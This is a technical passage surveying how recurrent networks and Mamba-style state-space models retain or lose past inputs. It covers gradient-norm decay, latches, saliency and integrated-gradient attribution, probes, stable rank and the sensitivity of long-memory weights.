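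The GRU's curve is close to a pure power law. It falls about 150-fold between lags 4 and 768, while the curves of the networks with one fixed or shared gate fall by at least 16 orders of magnitude. Its exponent is 0.95, close to the value of 1 that evenly spread rates would give. Livi also fitted a separate time constant to each unit, and the results support the mixture explanation. Nearly all units had the same time constant in the networks with a fixed or shared gate, but the time constants varied widely in the GRU and the network with one gate per unit. Most LSTM units had a time constant of about 2 steps, but a few were very slow, and these account for the long tail.

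The comparison depends partly on how the gates were initialized. Livi set the GRU's gates to keep about 95 percent of the state initially, and the LSTM's to keep about 50 percent. A time constant of 2 steps corresponds to a factor of 0.61 per step, so most LSTM units may have stayed near their starting value of 0.5. He warns that other initial biases could move the LSTM's curve.

AdamW also contributes to the envelope. Its step sizes affect learning, but they don't change how sensitive a trained network's state is to its inputs. For the GRU, AdamW's contribution grew about 3.6-fold between short lags and lag 768. Without it, the curve would fall roughly 500-fold instead of 150-fold, an exponent of about 1.2. For the LSTM, the contribution also grew about 3.6-fold, by lag 512, so the gates alone would give a decay rate nearer 0.0065 than 0.004.

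### The learnability window

Livi used the envelope to ask how far back a network could learn a dependency from a limited number of training sequences. At a given lag $\ell$, each sequence contributes a noisy estimate of the gradient that links the present to the state $\ell$ steps earlier. Averaging over $N$ sequences reduces the noise. The network can detect the dependency once the average signal stands out clearly enough:

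$$\frac{m(\ell)\, f(\ell)\, N^{1/\kappa}}{\sigma(\ell)} \ge d$$

Here $f(\ell)$ is the envelope, $m(\ell)$ measures how well the units' gradient signals line up, $\sigma(\ell)$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the required signal-to-noise ratio, which Livi set to 20. For Gaussian noise, $\kappa$ is 2 and the noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. When extreme values are more common, $\kappa$ is larger and averaging reduces the noise less. The learnability window is the largest lag that meets the condition.

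If $m$ and $\sigma$ stay roughly constant, the shape of the envelope determines how the window grows with more data. With exponential decay at rate $r$, ten times as much data adds $\ln 10 / (\kappa r)$ steps to the window. For Gaussian noise, this is 23 steps at $r = 0.05$ and 288 steps at $r = 0.004$. With a power law, ten times as much data multiplies the window by a constant factor, which is 3.4 for Gaussian noise and an exponent of 0.95. At the noisiest lag that Livi measured in the GRU, $\kappa$ was about 2.6, which would reduce the factor to 2.6.

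With 25,600 sequences, the average window was 162 steps for the shared gate, 316 for the fixed gate, 687 for one gate per unit, 763 for the GRU and 768 for the LSTM. The longest lag tested was 768, so the LSTM's true window may be longer. As the theory predicts, the networks with fast exponential decay have the shortest windows.

The window sizes don't match the simple formula. For the fixed gate, the window was close to zero until about 800 sequences. At a rate of 0.05, increasing the number of sequences from 800 to 25,600 should add about 35 steps, but the measured window reached 316. At that lag the envelope has fallen by a factor of millions, while averaging 25,600 sequences improves the signal-to-noise ratio only 160-fold. The noise must have fallen too, which is plausible because the statistic multiplies each unit's gradient term, noise included, by the same transport factor. In the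 LSTM, the estimated noise fell about 60-fold between lags 4 and 768, and Livi gives the LSTM's low noise as one reason for its long window. In the GRU, the estimated noise fell only threefold.

The window contains the lags at which the gradient carries a detectable signal. Livi describes this signal as necessary but not sufficient for learning, and doesn't claim that any of the networks fitted the task well.

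### Reading the decay from a state-space model

In an LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so the forget gates give only part of the state Jacobian. Many newer recurrent models avoid this complication. A state-space model updates its state linearly and puts the nonlinearities elsewhere in the layer. In Mamba, a widely used model of this kind, each number in the state follows

$$h_t = e^{a \Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t\, x_t$$

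where $a$ is a learned negative number, and the layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the input weight $b_t$ from the current input $x_t$ alone. The previous state affects the new one only through the factor $e^{a\Delta_t}$, which is therefore the exact state Jacobian for that number. Over a stretch of text, the Jacobian product is

$$e^{a(\Delta_{i+1} + \Delta_{i+2} + \cdots + \Delta_T)}$$

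so we can read the decay by adding up step sizes during a normal forward run. A small $\Delta_t$ both preserves the old state and keeps the current input out. A large one admits the input and erases more of the past.

This shortcut gives the decay within one layer. Computing $G$ also requires the effect of $x_i$ on $h_i$, which includes the effect of $x_i$ on its own step size. Real models stack many layers, and the input to a higher layer already depends on earlier tokens. A token can therefore influence a late state through another layer even after its effect within this layer has decayed.

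In older state-space models the transition is the same at every step, and its eigenvalues give the decay rates directly. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) found that the eigenvalues of a model with 32 state variables had absolute values of almost 1 both before and after training. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) compared several kinds of model and found that eigenvalues cluster near 1 on tasks that need long memory and near 0 on tasks that need selective forgetting.

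Eigenvalues near 1 can correspond to very different memory lengths. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) defines an effective horizon, the lag beyond which older inputs contribute less than a chosen amount. Close to the edge of stability, this horizon grows in proportion to the time constant, so it is about a hundred times longer at a decay factor of 0.9999 per step than at 0.99, although both would appear as a peak at 1 in a plot of eigenvalues.

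### How far back Mamba's state reaches

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, summarised Mamba's reach as the average distance between a layer's last output and the inputs that influence it. They wrote that output as a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, with weights that contain the product of decay factors. They then scaled the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 and used them to average the lag. If all inputs have equal weight, the average lag is about half the length of the text. If the weights shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$ per token, the average lag approaches $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ as the text gets longer, which is 99 tokens at $\lambda = 0.99$.

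They measured this distance in language models with 80 million parameters, each trained on a different length of text. The distance kept growing with the length of the test text, so no single geometric rate describes the layers as a whole, but it dropped steeply as a fraction of that length. Like the effective decay rate, the distance reduces a whole profile to one number, so it would be the same with half the weight on the first token and half on the last as with equal weights throughout.

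Ben-Kish and colleagues considered gradient norms as an alternative but rejected them, mainly because they depend on the loss, the task and the label. This objection applies to gradients of the loss, not to $G$, although measuring $G$ across several layers requires choosing what to include.

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) also found that training length limits how far back a model's sensitivity reaches. They examined individual channels, the parallel recurrences within a layer, in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on 2,000-token texts. Some channels responded only to nearby tokens. Others gave weights above 0.001 to nearly every token in a 2,000-token text but failed to cover a 16,000-token text.

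Suppose a channel's average step size lets it keep 37 percent of its state over 2,000 tokens, so that the exponent in the product is −1. If the average step stays the same, the exponent over 16,000 tokens is −8, and the channel keeps 0.03 percent. In practice the loss can be worse. Ben-Kish and colleagues summed the step sizes in each layer and found that in most layers the sum grew in proportion to text length. In layers 16 and 17, which reach furthest back, the sum started small and then grew exponentially, so the steps themselves were getting larger.

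Ye and colleagues call a channel "global" if its cumulative decay factor over the training length exceeds a threshold, which they chose to give the best accuracy on a set of long-text tasks. The threshold was 0.05 for Mamba2-1.3B, which corresponds to a time constant of about 670 tokens, and $10^{-30}$ for Mamba-1.4B, which corresponds to about 29 tokens. A channel in Mamba-1.4B can therefore count as global even if it has lost practically everything from the start of a 2,000-token text.

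### Changing the decay in a trained model

Because the step sizes control the decay, researchers can slow it without retraining and observe the effect on performance. Ben-Kish and colleagues kept only the tokens with the largest average step sizes in the deeper layers, which shortens the sum in the exponent. They tested this on a small Mamba model trained to find a hidden passkey in texts of 2,000 tokens. Without pruning, the model found the passkey every time in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, in 80 percent of trials at 16,000 tokens, and never at 32,000. With pruning, it succeeded every time up to 128,000 tokens, in tests with five passkey positions at each length.

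Ye and colleagues removed tokens only from the global channels. When a token's step size falls below a cutoff, their method leaves the state unchanged, with a decay factor of 1 and no new input. They chose the cutoff so that the total decay over a long text matches the total decay over a text of the training length. On LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks such as answering questions about documents and completing code, their method raised the average score of Mamba-1.4B from 8.4 to 17.3, while pruning tokens from all channels, as Ben-Kish and colleagues did, raised it to 13.4. The improvement is good evidence that decay was part of the problem, though even 17.3 is a low score.

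To isolate the effect of the decay, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, built a test version of Mamba2 that uses the model's own hidden states to adjust the step sizes and suppress the cumulative decay. The table compares this version with ordinary Mamba2 and LongMamba. Perplexity is averaged over five text lengths, and the last column is the average score on LongBench tasks.

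| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | LongBench score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 6,606 | 7.1 |
| LongMamba | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Test version with suppressed decay | 13.0 | 9.6 |

Suppressing the decay gave the best perplexity but recovered only about a third of LongMamba's gain on the tasks. Perplexity mostly measures how well a model predicts ordinary next words, which it can often do from recent text. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the fixed size of the state. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the state must eventually represent some different histories almost identically, even if nothing decays.

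## Can an input be remembered when its gradient norm is close to zero?

A gradient norm of zero at the input the network read doesn't show that the input was forgotten, because a function is constant only if its derivative is zero everywhere. Le and colleagues treat such an input as forgotten on the grounds that the state is then constant with respect to it.

### A unit that holds one bit

Take a single hidden unit with a recurrent weight of 3:

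$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

If $h_0 = 0$, the first input is 2 and all later inputs are 0, the state goes to 0.964, then 0.994, and settles at 0.995, because $\tanh(3 \times 0.995) \approx 0.995$. If the first input is −2 instead, the state settles at −0.995. At every later step, the state therefore has the same sign as the first input. A unit that stores a bit this way is called a latch.

Where tanh outputs 0.995, its slope is about 0.01, so each step multiplies a small change by $3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$. Ten steps multiply it by about $7 \times 10^{-16}$. The first input also pushes the unit onto a flat part of the curve, which contributes a factor of 0.07, so $G$ at a lag of ten steps is about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. After 30 steps, single-precision arithmetic rounds $G$ to exactly zero, but the unit still holds the sign of the first input.

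The large derivatives are at input values that the network did not receive. Moving the first input from −2 to 2 moves the final state from −0.995 to 0.995, so the derivative averages about 0.5 over that range. Nearly all of that change happens in a narrow band around zero. At an input of zero, the state stays at 0, each step triples a small change, and $G$ after ten steps is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. An input of just 0.0001 brings the state to 0.993.

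The unit keeps the sign of the first input but loses its size, and the tiny value of $G$ correctly reflects that loss. First inputs of 1 and 2 leave states that differ by about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ after ten steps.

In a unit with a recurrent weight of 0.0305, the state simply fades. After the same first input of 2, its gradient norm $G$ at a lag of ten steps is $5 \times 10^{-17}$, almost the same as the latch's. But changing the first input from 2 to −2 moves its final state by only about $10^{-15}$, so this unit has lost the sign that the latch remembers.

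### Why reliable storage makes the gradient vanish

Bengio and colleagues analysed this kind of unit in 1994. If the recurrent weight is above 1, the unit has one positive and one negative stable state. Inputs whose magnitude is below a threshold, which is 1.30 for a weight of 3, never change the sign of the state, however long they continue. Larger inputs change it only if they last long enough. With the same weight, three consecutive inputs of −2 move the unit from its positive state to its negative one, but two do not.

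| Recurrent weight | Stable state | Threshold for flipping the sign | Factor per step | Factor over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.53 | 0.17 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 | 0.031 | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 4 | ±0.999 | 2.15 | 0.005 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ |

A larger weight protects the bit better and makes the gradient vanish faster. Both effects occur because the update shrinks small shifts of the state away from its stable value, whether they come from a later, irrelevant input or from a small change to the original input.

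In a linear unit with a recurrent weight of exactly 1, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the gradient doesn't vanish, since $G$ is 1 at every lag. But the unit also adds up the noise in later inputs. If each of these inputs is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated noise after 400 steps has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the stored input.

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues also covers networks that cycle through several states, if the Jacobian's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value at those states. They left open whether the theorem holds for chaotic dynamics.

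Another experiment tested whether gradient descent could learn to set a latch. The network was a single unit, and training could adjust its recurrent weight, which started at 1.25, and the first three inputs. The remaining inputs were noise with a variance of 0.2. Training rarely succeeded on long sequences. The table suggests that 1.25 is a poor starting weight because its threshold is 0.08. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, so it can easily flip the state.

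Later work suggests that a vanishing gradient makes learning harder but not impossible. In *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026) trained GRUs to read one of eight symbols at the first step and name it at the last. After 100 training updates on sequences of 45 steps, the state of a GRU with ordinary starting biases was about ten orders of magnitude less sensitive to the first input than to the last. None of the five GRUs with these biases had learned the task after 5,000 updates, but all five had after 20,000.

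In the same study, faster early decay did not always go with worse learning. On the adding task with 200 and 400 steps, GRUs that initially lost about 23 percent of their sensitivity per step learned within 5,000 updates, while LSTMs that lost about 12 percent per step did not.

Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, trained more than 40,000 networks and found evidence against the common belief that vanishing or exploding gradients lead to poor learning of long dependencies. The learning rate substantially affected whether a network succeeded. They also found that trained networks can learn dynamics that do not fit the stable states in the 1994 analysis. So we can't assume that a trained network with a tiny $G$ has latched the input, or that every network that remembers does so by latching.

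Researchers still build and test latches. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) gives each unit its own two-state memory instead of relying on connections between units. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) uses the flip-flop task, in which a network receives brief positive or negative pulses and must output the sign of the latest one until the next arrives.

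### An LSTM whose gradient map missed the signal

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) studies saliency maps, which show the absolute derivative of a network's output with respect to each input. These derivatives contain the same Jacobian product as $G$.

Each example in their main experiments had 100 steps of 100 features, filled with Gaussian noise. They added 1 to a block of features in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other, and the LSTM had to tell the classes apart. They placed the block near the start, middle or end of the sequence.

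The maps were scored in two ways. The distance score is the sum of the differences between the map and an ideal map, divided by the number of informative features. The ideal map is 1 at the informative features and 0 elsewhere. A blank map scores 1, and lower is better. The overlap score is a weighted Jaccard similarity, and higher is better.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | Overlap | Distance |
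|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 1.003 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.985 |

With the signal in the middle, the LSTM classified nearly every example correctly, so it must have carried the information through the last 30 steps of noise, yet its map was no better than a blank one. With the signal at the start, accuracy was close to chance (50 percent). The LSTM had not learned to use the early signal, so a map that shows nothing there is correct for that network.

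Ismail and colleagues attribute both results to the forget gate, which removes old information until nothing is left. This could explain the early case but not the middle one, because an LSTM that had lost the information could not have reached 98.6 percent. Latching could explain the middle case. So could a very confident output if the maps are computed from the class probabilities, which barely change when the network is almost certain. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

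The overlap score is also less informative than it looks, because it compares the map with the absolute values of the inputs, including noise, rather than with the informative region. If the middle block covers all 100 features, an ideal map would score only about 0.29. The score also depends on the units of the gradient, so a map with small values everywhere scores close to zero even if its peaks are in the right places.

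Their experiment with brain scans gives stronger evidence that an LSTM can use inputs its map misses. The LSTM had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording that included a rest period after the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70 percent of the features in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from it. Removing that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the features ranked highest in a modified network's map reduced it by 6 percent.

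The modified network uses input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives a learned weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, instead of only the current input. The gradient can therefore go directly from the last step to the first input, without passing through every step in between. Accuracy was 100 percent wherever the block was, and the distance scores were 0.914, 0.891 and 0.903 from early to late, only about a tenth better than a blank map. Because the network can reread an early input at the end, it no longer needs to remember it, so its map can't show what an ordinary LSTM stores.

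Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) changed the training instead, in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. At each update, their method replaces the inputs that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalises the network if its output changes. This discourages the network from having large gradients at irrelevant inputs. On three synthetic datasets like those from 2019, the LSTM's saliency maps then highlighted the informative features equally well at every position.

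On a broader benchmark of ten synthetic datasets, the LSTM improved much less. The precision of its plain gradient maps was 0.113 below that of a random ranking after ordinary training and 0.119 below it after saliency-guided training. With integrated gradients, a method described below, precision was 0.083 below random after ordinary training and 0.024 below it after saliency-guided training. Saliency-guided training of an image classifier also took about 155 minutes instead of 47 and needed twice the memory.

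### Replacing an input

Both remedies produce a new network. To find out what an existing network has stored, we need a method that leaves it unchanged. The table shows the results of three such methods for the latch and the fading unit, ten steps after a first input of 2.

| Measurement | Latch | Fading unit |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | $6 \times 10^{-17}$ | $5 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Change in the state when the first input becomes −2 | 1.99 | $10^{-15}$ |
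| Integrated gradient from 0 to 2, exact | 0.995 | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Integrated gradient from 0 to 2, using 300 points | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Probe's accuracy on the sign of the first input, with noisy later inputs | 100% | 50% |

The simplest method is to replace the input, rerun the network and measure how far the state moves. This separates the two units, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing the latch's first input from 2 to 0 moves the state by 0.995, while changing it to 1 or 3 barely moves it. It's better to draw several replacements from the values the input takes in real data. If these are 2 and −2 with equal probability, the average change in the latch is also about 0.995.

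The effect can also depend on the example's class. If the replacement is always 2, the state changes only in sequences that started with −2. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) investigates such differences in four time series datasets.

For a sequence of 100 inputs with ten replacements each, this takes 1,000 reruns. Each rerun can start from the stored state just before the changed input, so together they take about as much computation as 500 full runs. Computing $G$ exactly with 200 hidden units takes as much as about 800 full runs.

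Replacing one input at a time misses information that several inputs each supply. If the latch's first two inputs are both 2, changing either one to 0 leaves the state at 0.995, so neither seems to matter. But changing both to 0 leaves the state at 0.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, avoid this problem by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the text before a chosen position. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. It is 0 if removing the early text changes nothing and can't exceed 1. For example, if an output layer converts the latch's state into a probability of $(1 + h)/2$ that the first input was positive, removing that input changes the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5, and the measure is about 0.5.

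When Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters was tested on texts four times as long as those used in training, removing the earliest tokens changed its predictions substantially. Here the lasting influence was a fault, since the model also predicted poorly on long texts. Removing tokens measures their effect on the output, so it can miss information that the state holds but the model doesn't currently use. It also measures the combined effect of the early text, so it doesn't identify which token mattered.

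### Integrating the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients look for the large derivatives that $G$ misses at the actual input. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ can be the output or one component of the hidden state. *TIMING* (2025) gives the formula for a classifier's output and describes a baseline of zero as typical for time series. The results for all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For the latch, this total is 0.995, all of it from the first input.

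A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points. For the latch, more than 99 percent of the integral comes from first inputs between 0 and 0.0001. If we divide the path into 300 equal intervals and evaluate the gradient at the middle of each, we get $2 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of 0.995. Finding the steep part reliably would take about 100,000 evenly spaced points. The error with 300 points is easy to detect, because the results should add up to the difference between the two values of $F$, and here they don't.

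*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) measured computation time on short texts. With 300 points, integrated gradients took 0.45 seconds per text, and a sequential version took 4.66 seconds. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value, took 0.05 seconds. These times are for a single output, and for a hidden state with 200 units we would need a separate integral for each unit.

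The latch's integrated gradient also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of −2 instead of 0, it is 1.99, and with a baseline of 1 it is almost zero.

The path can also pass through inputs that never occur. If the latch's first input is always 2 or −2, the entire result for the latch comes from values close to zero that the network never receives. This does no harm here, but it can make an irrelevant input look important. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) constructs a model that ignores a variable for all inputs that can occur but depends on it elsewhere. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods all gave the variable a nonzero score. So a gradient alone, whether zero or nonzero, does not show whether an input matters in real data.

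### Training a probe

A probe is a small model trained to recover a property of an earlier input from the hidden state alone. For the latch, a probe that checks whether the state is above zero recovers the sign of the first input every time, even if the later inputs are noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the fading unit, the same noise hides the trace of the first input, and the probe does no better than chance. A probe trained to tell whether the latch's first input was 1 or 2 would also fail under noise, since the latch doesn't store the input's size.

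Probing needs many sequences with known answers, and each property and lag needs its own probe. If a probe fails, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to read it. A successful probe may have relied on other inputs. For example, if the first and fifth inputs always have the same sign, the fifth is enough to recover the sign of the first. In text, neighbouring words often predict one another. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

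We can avoid choosing a property in advance by trying to recover the input itself. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) uses auto-encoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, to find out what Mamba's hidden state has forgotten. Earlier studies had mostly measured when Mamba forgets, not which parts of natural text it loses.

Another method needs neither gradients nor a trained probe. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, recorded how much each word changed the hidden state when the network read it and averaged the changes over a text. They considered gradients hard to apply because a hidden state is very sensitive to the previous one. Their method takes little compute, but it measures only the immediate change, not how much of it remains later. An input of 2 moves an empty latch by 0.96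 and a latch already at 0.995 by only 0.005, and neither number measures how long the latch will keep its sign.

None of these studies compares replacement, integration and probing on the same hidden state, but *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) provides a partial comparison for a model of stock-exchange order messages. The model's state is a weighted sum of each message's contribution, so we can calculate each message's share exactly. The newest message accounted for 58 percent of the state across all layers. A probe that read the balance between buying and selling from one layer got half of its signal from the last 56 messages and the rest from older ones.

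In the layer that the probe read, the newest message accounted for only 10 percent of the state, and half of the state came from the last 61 messages. Most of the contrast therefore came from combining that layer with others that mainly hold recent messages. This makes the contrast weaker evidence than it seems that the state holds useful old information in a small part of its total size.

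## Does a long-lasting influence make a usable memory?

The latch kept its input although its gradient norm had fallen almost to zero. The opposite also happens: $G$ can stay large at every lag although nobody could recover the inputs from the state. Take a linear network with two hidden units that turns its state by 90 degrees at each step and adds the new input to the first unit:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

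After four inputs the state is $(x_4 - x_2,\; x_3 - x_1)$. $G$ stays at 1 forever for every input, because a rotation preserves length. But the input sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 both produce the state (2, 2), so no readout can distinguish them.

By comparison, a four-unit delay line with connections of weight 1, a small version of the linear chain described earlier, has the state $(x_4, x_3, x_2, x_1)$ after the same four steps. The two contribution profiles are identical, but only the delay line's state still contains the four numbers.

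### How many inputs a state can separate

To see the difference, we place the derivative matrices of all the inputs side by side:

$$S_T = \left[\; \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_1} \;\; \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_2} \;\; \cdots \;\; \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_T} \;\right]$$

With $d$ hidden units and $n$ numbers per input, this matrix has $d$ rows and $nT$ columns. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which small input changes can move the state, is at most $d$. A state of 200 units can therefore separate small changes to at most 20 inputs of 10 dimensions each. With 21 inputs, some combination of small changes leaves the state unchanged to first order, even if each input has a large $G$. The matrix has rank 2 for the rotating network and rank 4 for the delay line.

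The rank counts a direction however weak it is. Dobson and Ragni therefore use the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest one:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

When $G$ is measured in the Frobenius norm, the contribution profile determines the numerator of the stable rank, which is $\sum_i G(i,T)^2$. The denominator also depends on the directions in which the inputs push the state. Suppose two inputs each have $G = 1$ and push the state in directions only 10 degrees apart. The rank is 2, but the stable rank is 1.01, and an error of 0.01 in the state can become an error of 0.08 in the recovered inputs.

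The rank limit applies to small changes in continuous inputs and does not always hold for discrete inputs. A single unit with the update $h_t = (h_{t-1} + x_t)/2$ stores a stream of zeros and ones in the binary digits of its state. In double precision it can hold about 50 of them, although its rank is 1. But noise of 0.001 erases everything older than about ten steps.

Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues distinguish whether a past state can influence the current one, whether that influence lasts, and how much information a state of fixed size and finite precision can hold. A flat gradient-norm profile is evidence only for the first two.

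### A network that gives every input its own place

Dobson and Ragni measured both quantities in networks with 200 hidden units over 100 steps. Before training, a network with an orthogonal recurrent matrix had steady contribution norms, but its stable rank levelled off well below 200. In an ordinary network it levelled off even sooner.

A linear network that receives one number at each step shows why this can happen. An orthogonal matrix divides the state into planes, each of which rotates independently at its own fixed speed. Random input weights put more of the signal into some planes than others, and this imbalance is the same for every input. With 200 units there are 100 planes, and the strongest one typically receives about five times the average. The stable rank then settles near 40, however long the sequence is.

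Dobson and Ragni's alternative, the "shift" network, is a large delay line. It divides the state into blocks, one for each time step. At each step, the new input enters the top block, every older block moves down one place, and an activation function acts on the whole state. The shift network's contributions were as uniform as the orthogonal network's, but its stable rank grew in proportion to the number of steps. The orthogonal network needed 16 units per time step to match the stable rank that the shift network reached with one.

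They then trained the networks on the copying and adding tasks, giving the hidden state eight units for every step in the sequence. The copying task with a delay of 100 steps has a sequence of 120 steps, so the state has 960 units.

| Task | Ordinary network | Orthogonal network | Shift network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, delay 100 | diverged | nearly solved it, then fell back to guessing | solved |
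| Copying, delay 250 | diverged | no better than guessing | solved |
| Adding, 100 and 250 steps | diverged | no better than a constant answer | solved |

These results are weaker evidence about rank than they look. The copying task requires the state to store ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, which takes at most 80 dimensions, and the orthogonal network had at least 960. The length-preserving networks of Arjovsky and colleagues and of Foucault and colleagues solved the task at longer delays. The training setup may explain the failure better than orthogonality does. One possible cause is the activation function, ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones at every step.

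A high stable rank did not guarantee a usable memory in the shift network either. The tanh version had the highest stable rank of the nonlinear versions, but it failed the adding task and was slow to beat guessing on the copying task.

The shift network's state also grows with the length of the sequence, so it loses the computational savings of a fixed-size state. For a sequence of 2,000 steps, it holds 16,000 numbers and updates all of them at every step, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. The network has few trained weights, however, because its recurrent matrix is fixed. Dobson and Ragni didn't include an LSTM or GRU in their comparison, so their experiments can't show whether a gated network would need such a large state. They leave the effect of gates on rank as an open question.

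### Why long memory makes the weights touchy

Suppose the state has room for everything the task needs. Gradient descent must still find the right weights, and this gets harder as influence lasts longer. For the linear unit that Zucchet and Orvieto studied, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, a constant input makes the effect easy to calculate. If every input is 1, the state approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$. Differentiating the update with respect to $\lambda$ gives

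$$\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda} = \lambda \frac{dh_{t-1}}{d\lambda} + h_{t-1}$$

In the long run this settles at $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, although no input's influence ever exceeds 1.

Suppose gradient descent trains $\lambda$ on half the squared error between the final state and its target. Near the best value of $\lambda$, the curvature of this loss is the square of the final state's sensitivity to $\lambda$. Gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature.

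| $\lambda$ | Final state | Sensitivity to $\lambda$ | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

A learning rate small enough for this weight would barely change most of the others. If $\lambda$ is far below its target, the loss is instead nearly flat because the gradient vanishes. Orthogonal recurrence removes vanishing and exploding gradients, but Zucchet and Orvieto point out that its weights may remain just as sensitive.

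They propose scaling the input by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which keeps the size of the state constant when the inputs are independent. They also propose training $\nu$ instead of $\lambda$, where $\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$, so that equal steps in $\nu$ move $\lambda$ less as it approaches 1. For example, raising $\nu$ by 0.1 takes $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.890, but from 0.99 only to 0.989.

| Sensitivity of the state to the trained number | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ |
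|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, no remedy | 16 | 501 |
| Independent inputs, scaled | 7.1 | 71 |
| Independent inputs, scaled and trained through $\nu$ | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Constant inputs, scaled and trained through $\nu$ | 4.1 | 14 |

The two remedies together remove almost all the dependence on $\lambda$ for independent inputs. Some of it remains for constant inputs, because the right scaling depends on how similar neighbouring inputs are.

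Gates have a similar effect. At a forget gate of 0.99, the slope of the gate function is almost the same as the factor that $\nu$ contributes. Gu and colleagues blamed this small slope for gates that hardly move, but here it keeps the training steps in proportion. In a four-layer language model at the start of training, GRU layers with chrono initialisation had gradients of about the same size for short and long time scales.

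In a network with many units, the layout of the recurrent matrix matters even more. Zucchet and Orvieto trained networks to imitate a linear network with ten hidden units whose memory they could lengthen. A fully connected linear network with 64 units performed poorly as that memory grew. A network whose units each have their own decay rate, with the two remedies built in, did much better with a tenth of the parameters. When Zucchet and Orvieto added the changes one at a time, most of the gain came from restricting the matrix to small blocks on the diagonal, although this makes the network slightly less expressive.

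In a fully connected matrix, every weight affects every decay rate, so the sensitive directions are spread over all the weights. Restricting the network to separate units does not reduce the sensitivity but concentrates it in a few weights. The optimiser Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, can then take small steps on those weights and larger ones elsewhere. Livi's learnability window concerns a different obstacle, which is whether the gradient signal can be distinguished from noise.

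Zucchet and Orvieto's calculations assume linear units that do not interact. They cover only training, not how much such a network can store.

### The price of staying contractive

One way to avoid overly sensitive weights is to keep the network safely contractive. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song calculates how much this worsens forecasts. The inputs $Z_t$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the network's contraction factor is $\rho < 1$. The state changes with the input at a rate of at most $K$, and the output changes with the state at a rate of at most $M$.

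Let $\beta_j$ be the average of the output times the $j$-th most recent input, which shows how much weight the forecast gives that input. For normally distributed inputs, this average equals the average derivative of the output with respect to the input, a fact known as Stein's identity. That derivative contains one readout factor, $j-1$ state Jacobians and one input factor, so for $j \ge 2$

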